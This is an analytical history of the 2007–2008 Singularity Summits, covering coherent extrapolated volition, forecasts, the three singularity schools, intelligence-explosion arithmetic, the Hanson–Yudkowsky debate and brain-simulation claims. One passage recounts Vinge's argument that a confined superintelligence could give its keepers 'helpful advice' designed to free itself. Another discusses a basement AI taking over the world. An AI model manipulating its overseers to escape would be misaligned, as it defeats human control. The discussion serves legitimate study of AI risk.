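Three years earlier, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had proposed a way out. The AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The Greeks might then have got an AI that outgrew slavery along with them. Whether the improved wishes of billions of people would agree on anything is another matter. (Yudkowsky joked that the paper, current as of May, would not be dreadfully obsolete until late June.)

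J. Storrs Hall, who researched nanotechnology and machine ethics, preferred giving machines a conscience to giving them fixed rules, which a clever enough machine could rewrite. He asked how the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law code, would have dealt with the fraud at the energy company Enron. Bailey looked it up and found a rule on fraud by herdsmen, who had to repay ten times the loss. A judge could extend that rule to energy traders, but would have to supply what it leaves out, which somewhat supports Hall's view.

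Hall also repeated the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Omohundro, by contrast, had used corporations as a warning. Hall thought that transparency, such as outside audits, helped keep corporations in check, and he wanted AI source code to be open for the same reason. The comparison is less reassuring than Hanson made it sound, because a corporation relies on its employees to think, and they can refuse orders or go to prison.

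Goertzel's title, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", implies that effort was the main thing missing. Yudkowsky thought more effort on building AGI would not help until somebody knew what goals to give it. Both worked for the Singularity Institute at the time.

Goertzel's nine-year forecast from 2007 pointed to 2016. In its coverage of a later summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported his remark that he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left. Both of those figures also give 2016. The famous AI event of that year was AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo could only play Go, and neither AGI nor a singularity arrived that year.

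Goertzel can answer that nobody really, really tried. That is fair, but a forecast with this condition is nearly impossible to refute and gives an audience little information about what will happen. Peter Voss, the founder of a company called Adaptive A.I., set no such condition. He said that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five", and he was wrong. Kurzweil, who appeared by video link, predicted they would arrive before 2030.

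In a later forecast, reported in IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, Goertzel expected a single computer to have roughly the computing power of a human brain by 2029 or 2030, and that of all human society 10 to 15 years later. He doubted that language models could reach AGI by themselves but thought they could be one component of it.

### "A period, not an event"

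Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at MIT and a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was the best-known sceptic on the programme, but he accepted that AGI was possible. In *The Panasonic Professor*, the blogger goatchurch (2007) quotes him pointing out that he had said "when", not "if". In his talk, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", Brooks objected to dramatic talk of "techno salvation and techno holocaust".

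Brooks began by imagining two people watching the first hot-air balloon in Paris in 1783. They might worry that it would crash and burn the city down, but not about noise near airports, because they could not imagine airports. Brooks suspected that questions about whether to fear AGI were similarly limited by what people could imagine. He said films encourage this mistake by adding one thing to the present world. His example was *Bicentennial Man*, in which a family owns a fully working android but still pours its own orange juice (quoted in *Singularity Summit*, a 2008 post on the blog Culture Monkey).

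Brooks expected people to change as well. Cochlear implants already connected electronics to the nervous system, and later implants would do more. By the time AGI arrived, there might be no clear line between "us" and "them", and people might not notice its arrival.

This is a good argument against imagining a superintelligence released into the world of 2007, but it is weaker against a hard takeoff, which would leave the world no time to change. Brooks assumed gradual progress, which Yudkowsky and Omohundro had given reasons to doubt, though they had not shown that progress would be fast.

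Brooks treated weapons as a more urgent problem than most of the believers did. He said the time had come to deal with robots that choose their own targets, and he wanted the Geneva Conventions to cover them. Hibbard had called for a similar treaty the year before. An audience member then asked whether Brooks should be developing robots for the American government at all, since iRobot supplied the military. Brooks answered that scientists had faced this question since Leonardo da Vinci and that it was not specific to AI.

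On 1 January 2018, Brooks set out his scepticism in long tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He has marked them every year since. The latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), includes one section on what he had nearly got wrong and another on what he had missed in 2018. He opened it with a saying that nothing is ever as good or as bad as it first seems, which is almost exactly what he told the summit in 2007.

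Brooks also listed five new predictions for the period up to January 2036. In one, he predicted that only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, would matter to whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. Later in 2026, he dropped the old tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Few of the dates were still to come, and many of the technologies had developed in ways nobody had expected. He had warned about such unexpected developments in his 2007 talk, and the warning also applied to his own sceptical predictions.

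Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, opened the second day with "The history and future of technological change". He doubted that progress in general was accelerating. World output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Such growth is still exponential, doubling output about every 44 years, but Kurzweil's picture might lead you to expect a rising rate. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology and that output figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey thought this was an excellent point. An Apple II cost the equivalent of $7,800 in 1977, while a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149 in 2007.

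Norvig had also searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous". According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), an attendee's report, he found claims of novelty at about the same rate from 1968 onwards and took this as a sign that AI was not close to a major advance. But researchers may well claim novelty equally often whether or not they are close to a breakthrough, and within about five years neural networks had transformed the field.

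Norvig said AGI would need to learn continuously and efficiently from lots of data, and the data at least proved essential. He also wanted it to represent the world in a probabilistic form of logic, which language models have done without. Brooks asked him if anything unexpected had emerged from Google's huge systems. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reported his reply that "we were all surprised at how game theoretic it is". Google had set out to index the web, which had then started to change in response.

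Norvig, like Brooks, said that the singularity was a period rather than a point in time, and that people would one day look back and see that a big change had happened. By 2023 he thought some of that change had already happened. That year he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas published an essay in Noema magazine titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

The forecaster Paul Saffo, who gave no dates, complained that artists and poets nearly always imagine bad technological futures, and warned that if people can only imagine an awful future, they will get one. The Long Now Foundation's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that he read out the only cheerful exception he could find, Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem of that name, in which computers look after people and animals in a kind of electronic meadow. Saffo was expressing a hope more than making an argument. People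 who vividly imagine a disaster sometimes prevent it, and the institute that had invited him was relying on that.

### Thiel on how to invest

Peter Thiel asked what an investor should do if a singularity is possible. He started from the view that very good and very bad futures are both more likely than people think. Either there would be "the biggest boom ever" or the world would blow up, and nobody could profit from the second outcome. Even gold coins buried in some forgotten corner of the planet would be useless, he said, because there would be nothing to buy with them and some humans or robots would probably have taken them already. He concluded that investors have no choice but to bet on the good outcome as aggressively as they can.

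Half of this is sound. If every investment is worthless after a catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe makes no difference to which investment is best. But Thiel's two outcomes leave out a third, in which no singularity happens and people still have bills to pay. Let *g* be the chance of a good singularity and *n* the chance of an ordinary future. The aggressive bet has the higher average return when

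*g* × (its extra gain in the good future) > *n* × (its extra loss in the ordinary one)

Suppose that the chances are 2 per cent for a good singularity, 18 per cent for a catastrophe and 80 per cent for an ordinary future. The bet pays 100 times the stake after a good singularity and otherwise nothing, while a safe investment doubles in either future that people survive. On average, the bet returns 2 times the stake and the safe investment 1.64 times, so the bet is better by that measure, although there is an 80 per cent chance that the future is ordinary and the investor is broke. If the bet paid only 50 times the stake, its average return would be lower than the safe investment's. So the odds of a good singularity do matter, unless the investor is already sure that the future will not be ordinary.

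Under the formula, the aggressive bet looks better by comparison if catastrophe becomes more likely and an ordinary future less likely. Share prices could therefore rise as the danger grows, so a soaring market in AI shares would not be evidence that AI is safe.

Thiel used the same idea to explain past bubbles. According to *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), he described the booms of the previous 30 years as bets on the singularity, or on stand-ins for it such as globalisation. In the 1980s investors bet on Japan, whose government was paying for an ambitious AI programme, and later they bet on the internet. Those bets were wrong, but he did not think every such bet could fail. "One of them is going to be real," he said, "or the world is going to come to an end." This again leaves out the possibility that every boom is a mistake and the world continues as before.

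His practical advice was better than his theory. He told the audience that AI was perhaps the only theme that made sense for venture capital because it was so out of fashion, and the best investments are in true things that nobody else has noticed. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) presented the talk as evidence of his foresight, citing the later valuations of companies such as Google and Facebook. It also noted that he spoke only months before the financial crash, so anyone who followed his advice immediately would have had to hold their investments through it to benefit.

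## Three rival meanings of "singularity"

Thiel, Brooks and Norvig all talked about the singularity at the 2007 summit, but not about the same thing. Thiel meant an event that would make or ruin investors, while Brooks and Norvig meant a long period that people would recognise only afterwards. Yudkowsky told the audience that there were three main schools of thought, and Yudkowsky (2007) set them out that month in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, on the institute's blog. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. (He also described a fourth, mocking sense, for people who knew the subject only from newspapers.)

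### Accelerating Change

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that the next few decades will bring more change than the last few, because technology helps people make more technology. People tend to expect about the same amount. Bailey reports that Norvig gave the example at the summit of a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, in which one person at a time could search an archive of a few billion pages and get answers in tens of seconds. Twenty years after the novel came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people at once in tenths of a second.

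This school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark. The school's main text is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it needed a century of progress at the current rate, but he thought the rate was doubling every decade, so the century would take only 25 years. His figure is right only if progress throughout each decade happens at the rate reached by the decade's end. If the rate climbs smoothly, 25 years produce about 67 years' worth of progress, and the full century takes 30.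 The five-year difference hardly affects the core claim, but it matters to a school that promises precise dates. At the 2009 summit, Béla Nagy tested how well such curves predict.

### Event Horizon

The second school, Event Horizon, is named after the boundary around a black hole, past which outside observers cannot see. Its only listed advocate was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who had found it hard to write about characters far more intelligent than himself. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with better brains would differ in kind from one that just had better gadgets.

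The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world with machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky explained it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did. But a beginner who cannot predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. In his talk about drives, Omohundro made this second kind of prediction, about what a superior machine would achieve rather than how.

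The original text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

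Vinge did not think people could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. Yudkowsky used the same factor at the summit, saying that a mind sped up a million times could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Vinge considered speed the less important difference between such a mind and a human one. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

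### Intelligence Explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

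Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge quoted this clause. Yudkowsky (2013) left it out of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though the institute existed because the condition might not be met. Good also thought that somebody would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century.

The core claim is Good's feedback loop, which Yudkowsky had described at the first summit. The loop does not require AI, since people with computer links in their brains would probably use their new abilities to design better links. In the strong claim, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. It then reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself as the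 advocates, and the philosopher David Chalmers presented a more careful version of the argument at the 2009 summit.

### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky told the summit that the schools' core claims "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". If technology is accelerating, smarter minds should arrive sooner, and if smarter minds arrive, technology should accelerate and the future should become stranger.

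The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If machines become smarter than people before then, the forecaster is predicting what minds beyond human understanding will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. The forecast also conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because those minds would not take the usual two years over each doubling. These two claims conflict with each other as well, because nobody can justifiably predict an explosion if the future is absolutely unpredictable.

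Yudkowsky had put the second of these conflicts into numbers in 1996, when he was 17, in an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. At a fixed pace of one doubling every two years, computing power grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, and anyone can draw the curve. Now suppose that machines as capable as human researchers take over the research, and that they run on the chips they design. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, and the one after that takes six months:

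2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more follow in the time left.

Hanson (1996) objected on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum, that computing power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky had not shown that every doubling would take two years of the machines' subjective time. Yudkowsky's sum also assumes that doublings never get harder, that manufacturing causes no delays, and that there are no physical limits.

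The total time depends heavily on how quickly the intervals shrink. If each interval is only a tenth shorter than the last, the total is 20 years instead of four. If the intervals run 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years, each is still shorter than the one before, but the total grows without limit. Accelerating progress therefore does not by itself imply a date by which infinitely many doublings will have occurred.

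Yudkowsky (1998) conceded on the mailing list that his scenario "does not describe a plausible situation" and said he had meant it to illustrate feedback. But he also wrote in the same message that, with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

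In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how fast Intel's engineers would improve chips if they had to use computers from 1998, or were given sealed ones from 2018. He thought it would be a mistake to expect the pace to change in proportion to the computers' speed. The engineers would still have the same brains, but the loop in his 1996 calculation depends on the researchers themselves speeding up.

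### How much feedback is enough

The strong Intelligence Explosion leads to a different sum, which counts improvements instead of years. If each improvement makes possible *k* more of the same size, then for *k* below 1 the total, including the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, and at *k* = 0.99 it is 100. At *k* = 1 or above, the total has no limit. The formula assumes that improvements stay the same size and that *k* stays constant, although the easy improvements presumably come first.

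In a five-minute talk for a small conference, Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it tilts even a little. The formula gives a less dramatic result at *k* = 0.9, where a small improvement leads to a total improvement ten times as large and then stops.

Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it measures how many new neutrons each neutron produces. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a pile of uranium and graphite to *k* = 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. He had time because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of other atoms. Without this delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

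*k* determines whether the process keeps going, and the time between rounds determines how fast it goes. With *k* = 1.1, ten years of improvements add up to nearly 490 times the first one if each round takes three months, but less than five times the first if each round takes three years.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described three outcomes. With *k* well below 1, AI research fizzles, and a million copies of a genius accomplish only slightly more than a single copy. With *k* just above 1, growth continues roughly as it does in the world economy now. An explosion requires *k* to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short.

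Chess has supplied some evidence for the fizzle, though its strength depends partly on how returns are measured. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, charted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and found that they rose in nearly a straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. Measured by ratings, that looks like steeply diminishing returns. Measured by the odds of winning, the programs' performance also grew exponentially, because a lead of 100 rating points means winning 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. There is no agreed measure of intelligence.

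### Does the division hold up?

Vinge belongs to all three schools. He based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware, as Kurzweil did. He also quoted Good at length and called the runaway the essence of the singularity. He did not hold the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to him, since he ended his paper by describing minds after the singularity, which would communicate far faster than speech and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

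The division fits Kurzweil's forecasts better than the argument behind them. He dates events by extending curves, but he explains the curves by feedback, since each generation of tools helps to build the next. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) wrote this out as equations in which knowledge and technology drive each other, while the computing resources for research grow exponentially by themselves. Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, saw no reason why those resources should not depend on knowledge too. If they did, Kurzweil's smooth curve would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil had considered such models and tentatively rejected them because he thought infinite information unlikely.

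Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including the moment when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow down. He agreed that Yudkowsky's three were the major groups, though he credited Bostrom with noticing them first, in 1998. He listed the Singularity Institute under a separate meaning, because its website defined the singularity simply as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. That definition didn't involve an intelligence explosion, and it lacked premises and conclusions, which Yudkowsky had complained were missing from most other definitions.

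The main difference is that Sandberg compared models of growth where Yudkowsky had compared schools of thought. He asked whether each change would be local or global and fast or slow, and what equation it followed. Many of the models come down to something like

d*X*/d*t* = *g* *X*^φ

where *X* is the amount of knowledge or technology, *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, as in Accelerating Change. If φ is even slightly above 1, *X* becomes infinite at a finite time. Below 1, *X* keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. On this view, two of Yudkowsky's schools can differ by the value of a single number. Sandberg did not take the infinity literally. He read it as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date.

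One of Sandberg's examples was a model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, published in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability and computing power per dollar is doubling every four years. The machines join the human researchers, and the doubling time shrinks as the number of researchers grows. Sandberg calculated that the model reaches infinity in under five years at one level of spending and in about 11 years at a tenth of that level. At a hundredth, it takes about 21 years, a delay of only about 17 years for a 99 per cent cut in spending.

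None of this work modelled minds that design smarter minds. Sandberg described "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur" and thought this might be both the most important and the hardest problem in the field.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted that AI could transform the economy quickly. He had modeled the last two million years of human output as three eras of steady growth, in which the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. He thought another jump in the growth rate might come this century, after which the economy could double in months.

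Hanson doubted that one small group could leap ahead of everybody else. His post *Foom Debate, Again* describes Yudkowsky's scenario as a cheap machine in a basement that becomes able to take over the world in, say, a weekend. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sound of an explosion. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson adds that the small team would first have to find one big innovation in AI software.

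Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, in which Hanson uses Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. If any small team was going to improve itself beyond everyone else's reach, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community.

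Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting because Engelbart's mouse did not give his engineers better brains. He argued that throughout history, the products of an improving process have barely changed the process itself. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not improve evolution, and people invented science without redesigning the brain. He allowed a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution works. But he argued that an AI that could rewrite all of its own code would break this pattern, so past growth rates are no guide to how fast it would improve.

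Hanson argued that if changes to the improving process matter most, they should line up with the great speed-ups in history. He judged that at most two of the five main events in the early fossil record fitted. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. He asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next speed-up if such changes had not caused the earlier ones. Five months later, Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new breed of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but needs 10 per cent more food may be a better design, yet the land will support fewer of them.

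Hanson's question is good, and Yudkowsky's answer makes his theory hard to check against history. But Hanson's method also rests on little history, only three eras and the two jumps between them. Engelbart is also a single case, and his researchers were all human.

### The feedback claim now

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides Good's loop into three parts that people can measure separately: AI improving its own software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. They expect AI to take over these jobs in that order. Each type of explosion in the table adds the next job. The last column gives the possible growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

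| Type | What AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Chip research and design as well | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories as well | Years, to build a factory | About 90% | 10²³ times, with energy captured on Earth |

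The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They depend on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If software twice as good supplies twice as much AI research labour, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last at 1.2. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, and progress slows down too much for an explosion. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each interval is half the last, is the extreme case where doublings never get harder.

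Davidson and colleagues give Hanson's view some support. They think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because developers have limited chips and need about three months to train a new model. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, power stations and factories in many countries, which is much closer to what Hanson describes than to the machine in the basement. But they also think a software explosion could put one company far ahead of everyone else without it having to wait for a new factory.

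The chances in the table apply only if AI has already taken over the work in the loop. Until then, the work left to people limits the pace. If AI did half of all research work instantly and at no cost, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of it, research would go ten times as fast.

Davidson and colleagues expect progress to jump when AI takes over a loop, but this speed-up is not yet an explosion, and progress may slow down again if the loop is too weak. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. Explosions that also need better chips or new factories come later and start somewhat slowly before becoming extremely fast.

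In a more gradual scenario, progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once robots are building the factories, because better software and chip designs are not enough. Davidson and colleagues think strategists have paid little attention to either possibility, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and much construction.

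## 2008: industry speakers and a public debate with a critic

The third summit, held in San Jose on 25 October 2008, dealt less with self-improving AI than the second. Many of the speakers ran companies or corporate laboratories. They included Intel's chief technology officer, the head of a brain-simulation group at IBM, and the founder of HowStuffWorks, a website that explains technology. The institute's announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008*, had named Yudkowsky, Thiel and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as speakers, but MIRI lists no talk by any of them that year. The Daily Grail's report, *Singularity Summit 2008*, describes a sell-out audience of 500.

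Vernor Vinge opened the day in conversation with Bob Pisani, a reporter for the business channel CNBC. Wood (2008), who was in the audience, reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that Vinge still expected a singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters". Vinge thought hundreds of thousands of people in many industries were bringing it closer, mostly without realising it, because each small improvement made money.

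Vinge also told Pisani that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed", and he advised forecasters to work through scenarios and read more science fiction. The advice was odd because his own date for the singularity rested partly on the steady improvement of hardware. Several other speakers that day argued from trend lines.

### Faster chips and a simulated brain

Justin Rattner of Intel spoke about whether computers would keep improving as fast as Kurzweil's forecasts required. In *Will machines outsmart man?*, a Guardian article, Grossman (2008) quotes him admitting that Moore's law had "in some sense" ended the year before, when the standard silicon transistor reached its limits. Intel's engineers had then reinvented the transistor with new materials, and Rattner expected such solutions to keep coming. That August, Intel (2008) had publicized his prediction that the gap between people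 and machines would close by 2050, and had announced research into three-dimensional transistors and replacements for silicon.

According to the Daily Grail, Rattner had a plan for at least ten more years of Moore's law, after which computers would be at least 1,000 times more powerful. But over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies power by only about 100, and doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. A 1,000-fold increase in ten years requires doubling every year, so part of the gain would have to come from something besides packing more transistors onto each chip.

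Intel did start selling chips with three-dimensional transistors in 2012, but a later generation of its chips arrived years late. Much of the computing power behind recent AI came from linking huge numbers of chips together, many of them descended from graphics chips. Rattner was right that engineers would find ways to keep computing power growing, though they spent far more money to do it.

Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM group, joked that its modest goal was to understand and build a brain "as quickly and cheaply as possible", TechNewsWorld reported. In 2007 the group had simulated 55 million neurons joined by 442 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, which was about the scale of a rat's cortex. The model used 8 terabytes of memory on a supercomputer with 32,768 processors and ran at a tenth of natural speed. Modha thought an IBM supercomputer might simulate a human brain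 at full speed by 2018.

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from about 100 trillion to a quadrillion. Modha's forecast required about 2,300 times as much computing as the rat model at the lower figure, or 11 doublings in ten years, and more than 14 doublings at the higher one. Under Moore's law, computing power would double five to seven times in that period.

The group went on to build much larger models, and in November 2009 it announced one with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, about the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who was building detailed models of rat neurons in Switzerland, wrote to IBM and accused it of misleading the public. He complained that each simulated neuron was a mere point, without the branches and chemistry of a real one. In 2012 the group passed 100 trillion synapses, but that model ran about 1,500 times slower than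 a brain. Nobody had a human-scale simulation running at full speed by 2018.

Modha had already conceded much of Markram's point. Grossman quotes Modha calling any simulation "a kind of 'cartoon'" and adding that biophysical realism was not the focus of the work. The dispute was largely about whether IBM should use an animal's name to describe a simplified simulation. Neuron count measures a simulation's size, and the cat-scale model could not do anything a cat does.

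### Horgan's argument

John Horgan, a science writer, thought that anyone hoping to build a mind this way lacked a theory of how brains produce one. That June the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had published a special issue on the singularity, including an article by Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*. He described how believers estimate the power of a brain. They take a quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten electrical pulses a second, and count each pulse as one operation:

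10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations a second

Horgan accepted that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends continued. He did not think it would matter much, because neuroscientists had no idea how a brain makes a conscious mind. The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel had told him, "No one has the foggiest notion."

Horgan called the missing knowledge the neural code, meaning the rules that turn pulses into perceptions, memories and intentions. Eight years later, he described possible codes in a revised version, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, published in Scientific American. In a rate code, only the number of pulses matters, so the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing. In a temporal code, the timing matters too, so the two sequences can mean different things. Other proposed codes depend on many neurons firing together. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan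 that there might be no universal code.

The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that brains also process information through genes and hormones, so an estimate of 10 quadrillion operations a second could be far too low. He argued that even if a machine recorded everything in his brain as he watched a red bus, scientists could not tell what he was feeling without knowing his life history, which included nearly being run over by a bus as a child. Horgan concluded that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and transfer it to another medium.

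This does not follow. If the accident still affects how Rose reacts to buses, it must have left some trace in his brain or body, and a complete enough copy would include that trace even if nobody could interpret it. The example is better evidence against mind-reading than against uploading. But Horgan's uncertainty about the code is still a serious problem for uploading, because nobody knows how much detail a copy would need.

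In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial for the IEEE Spectrum issue, Glenn Zorpette scorned Kurzweil but agreed with him that the brain is a computer. He expected machines to become conscious eventually. He complained that believers chose dates early enough to save themselves, since a machine that becomes conscious in 400 years is no use to anyone hoping to be uploaded. In the same issue, Koch and Tononi (2008) also expected artificial consciousness "eventually", though perhaps not in the way it happens in popular scenarios.

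Kurzweil's reply, *The singularity* (2008), appeared in the magazine in October, the month of the summit. He thanked the editors for the special issue but wished they had chosen "skeptics who do their homework". He wrote that Horgan cited Kurzweil's books without seeming to have read them and left out their main arguments.

### The debate in San Jose

IEEE Spectrum was a partner of the summit, and Zorpette moderated the debate. Horgan broadened his criticism from brains to technology in general. According to Wood, Horgan said that nuclear fusion, the fight against infectious diseases, Richard Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness had all stagnated. Horgan also accused singularity enthusiasts of using rhetoric better suited to religion, which he thought could damage the standing of science when it needed public support.

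Kurzweil answered much as he had answered Norvig the year before, saying that his claim was about information sciences, not every technology. He added that medicine was becoming an information science. He showed graphs from his 2005 book, which had mostly ended around 2002, with new data up to 2007. Wood, who had sometimes found Kurzweil prone to overstatement, thought he argued with restraint and good evidence this time.

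Kurzweil's answer depends on when a field becomes an information science, which is hard to decide. If exponential growth is the test, a field without growth can never be evidence against him. He did classify solar energy as an information science in advance. According to the Daily Grail, he said solar production had doubled every year for 20 years and was only eight doublings, or about ten years, from meeting nearly all the world's energy needs. Solar power grew very fast over those ten years, but in 2018 it supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's electricity.

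Horgan's list has not held up perfectly either. In 2017, American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, which shows that a field can seem to make little progress for decades and then start to produce results.

Horgan asked whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different substrate. According to Grossman, Kurzweil replied that the key was amplifying intelligence, and that a machine with emotional intelligence that passed the Turing test would convince people it was conscious. He admitted that this would not be a philosophical demonstration. His point about consciousness was sensible, but it did not answer Horgan's question about the neural code.

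Kurzweil had addressed software more directly elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his statement that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), he said that brain-scanning resolution was roughly doubling each year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions.

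He also argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan attacked this argument in 2010 in *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American piece in which he remembered the summit as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He said geneticists and neuroscientists had spent the past decade or two finding more complexity, which had held up new treatments.

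Fifty million bytes of genetic information is one byte for every 20 million of the brain's quadrillion synapses, so the genome cannot list every connection. A brain must grow from fairly compact rules and then learn. Kurzweil was right about that, but compact rules can still be very hard to work out from the brain they produce. Better data does not guarantee understanding either. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and more than two decades later they still could not predict most of the worm's behaviour from it.

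### What later AI has tested

Horgan's argument counts against human-level AI only if building it requires understanding the brain. Kurzweil mostly assumed that it did, but disagreed with Horgan about how long that would take. Others at the summit had different plans. Goertzel, for example, still meant to start with virtual pets and babies, and hoped his OpenCog software would lead from them to virtual scientists that read research papers.

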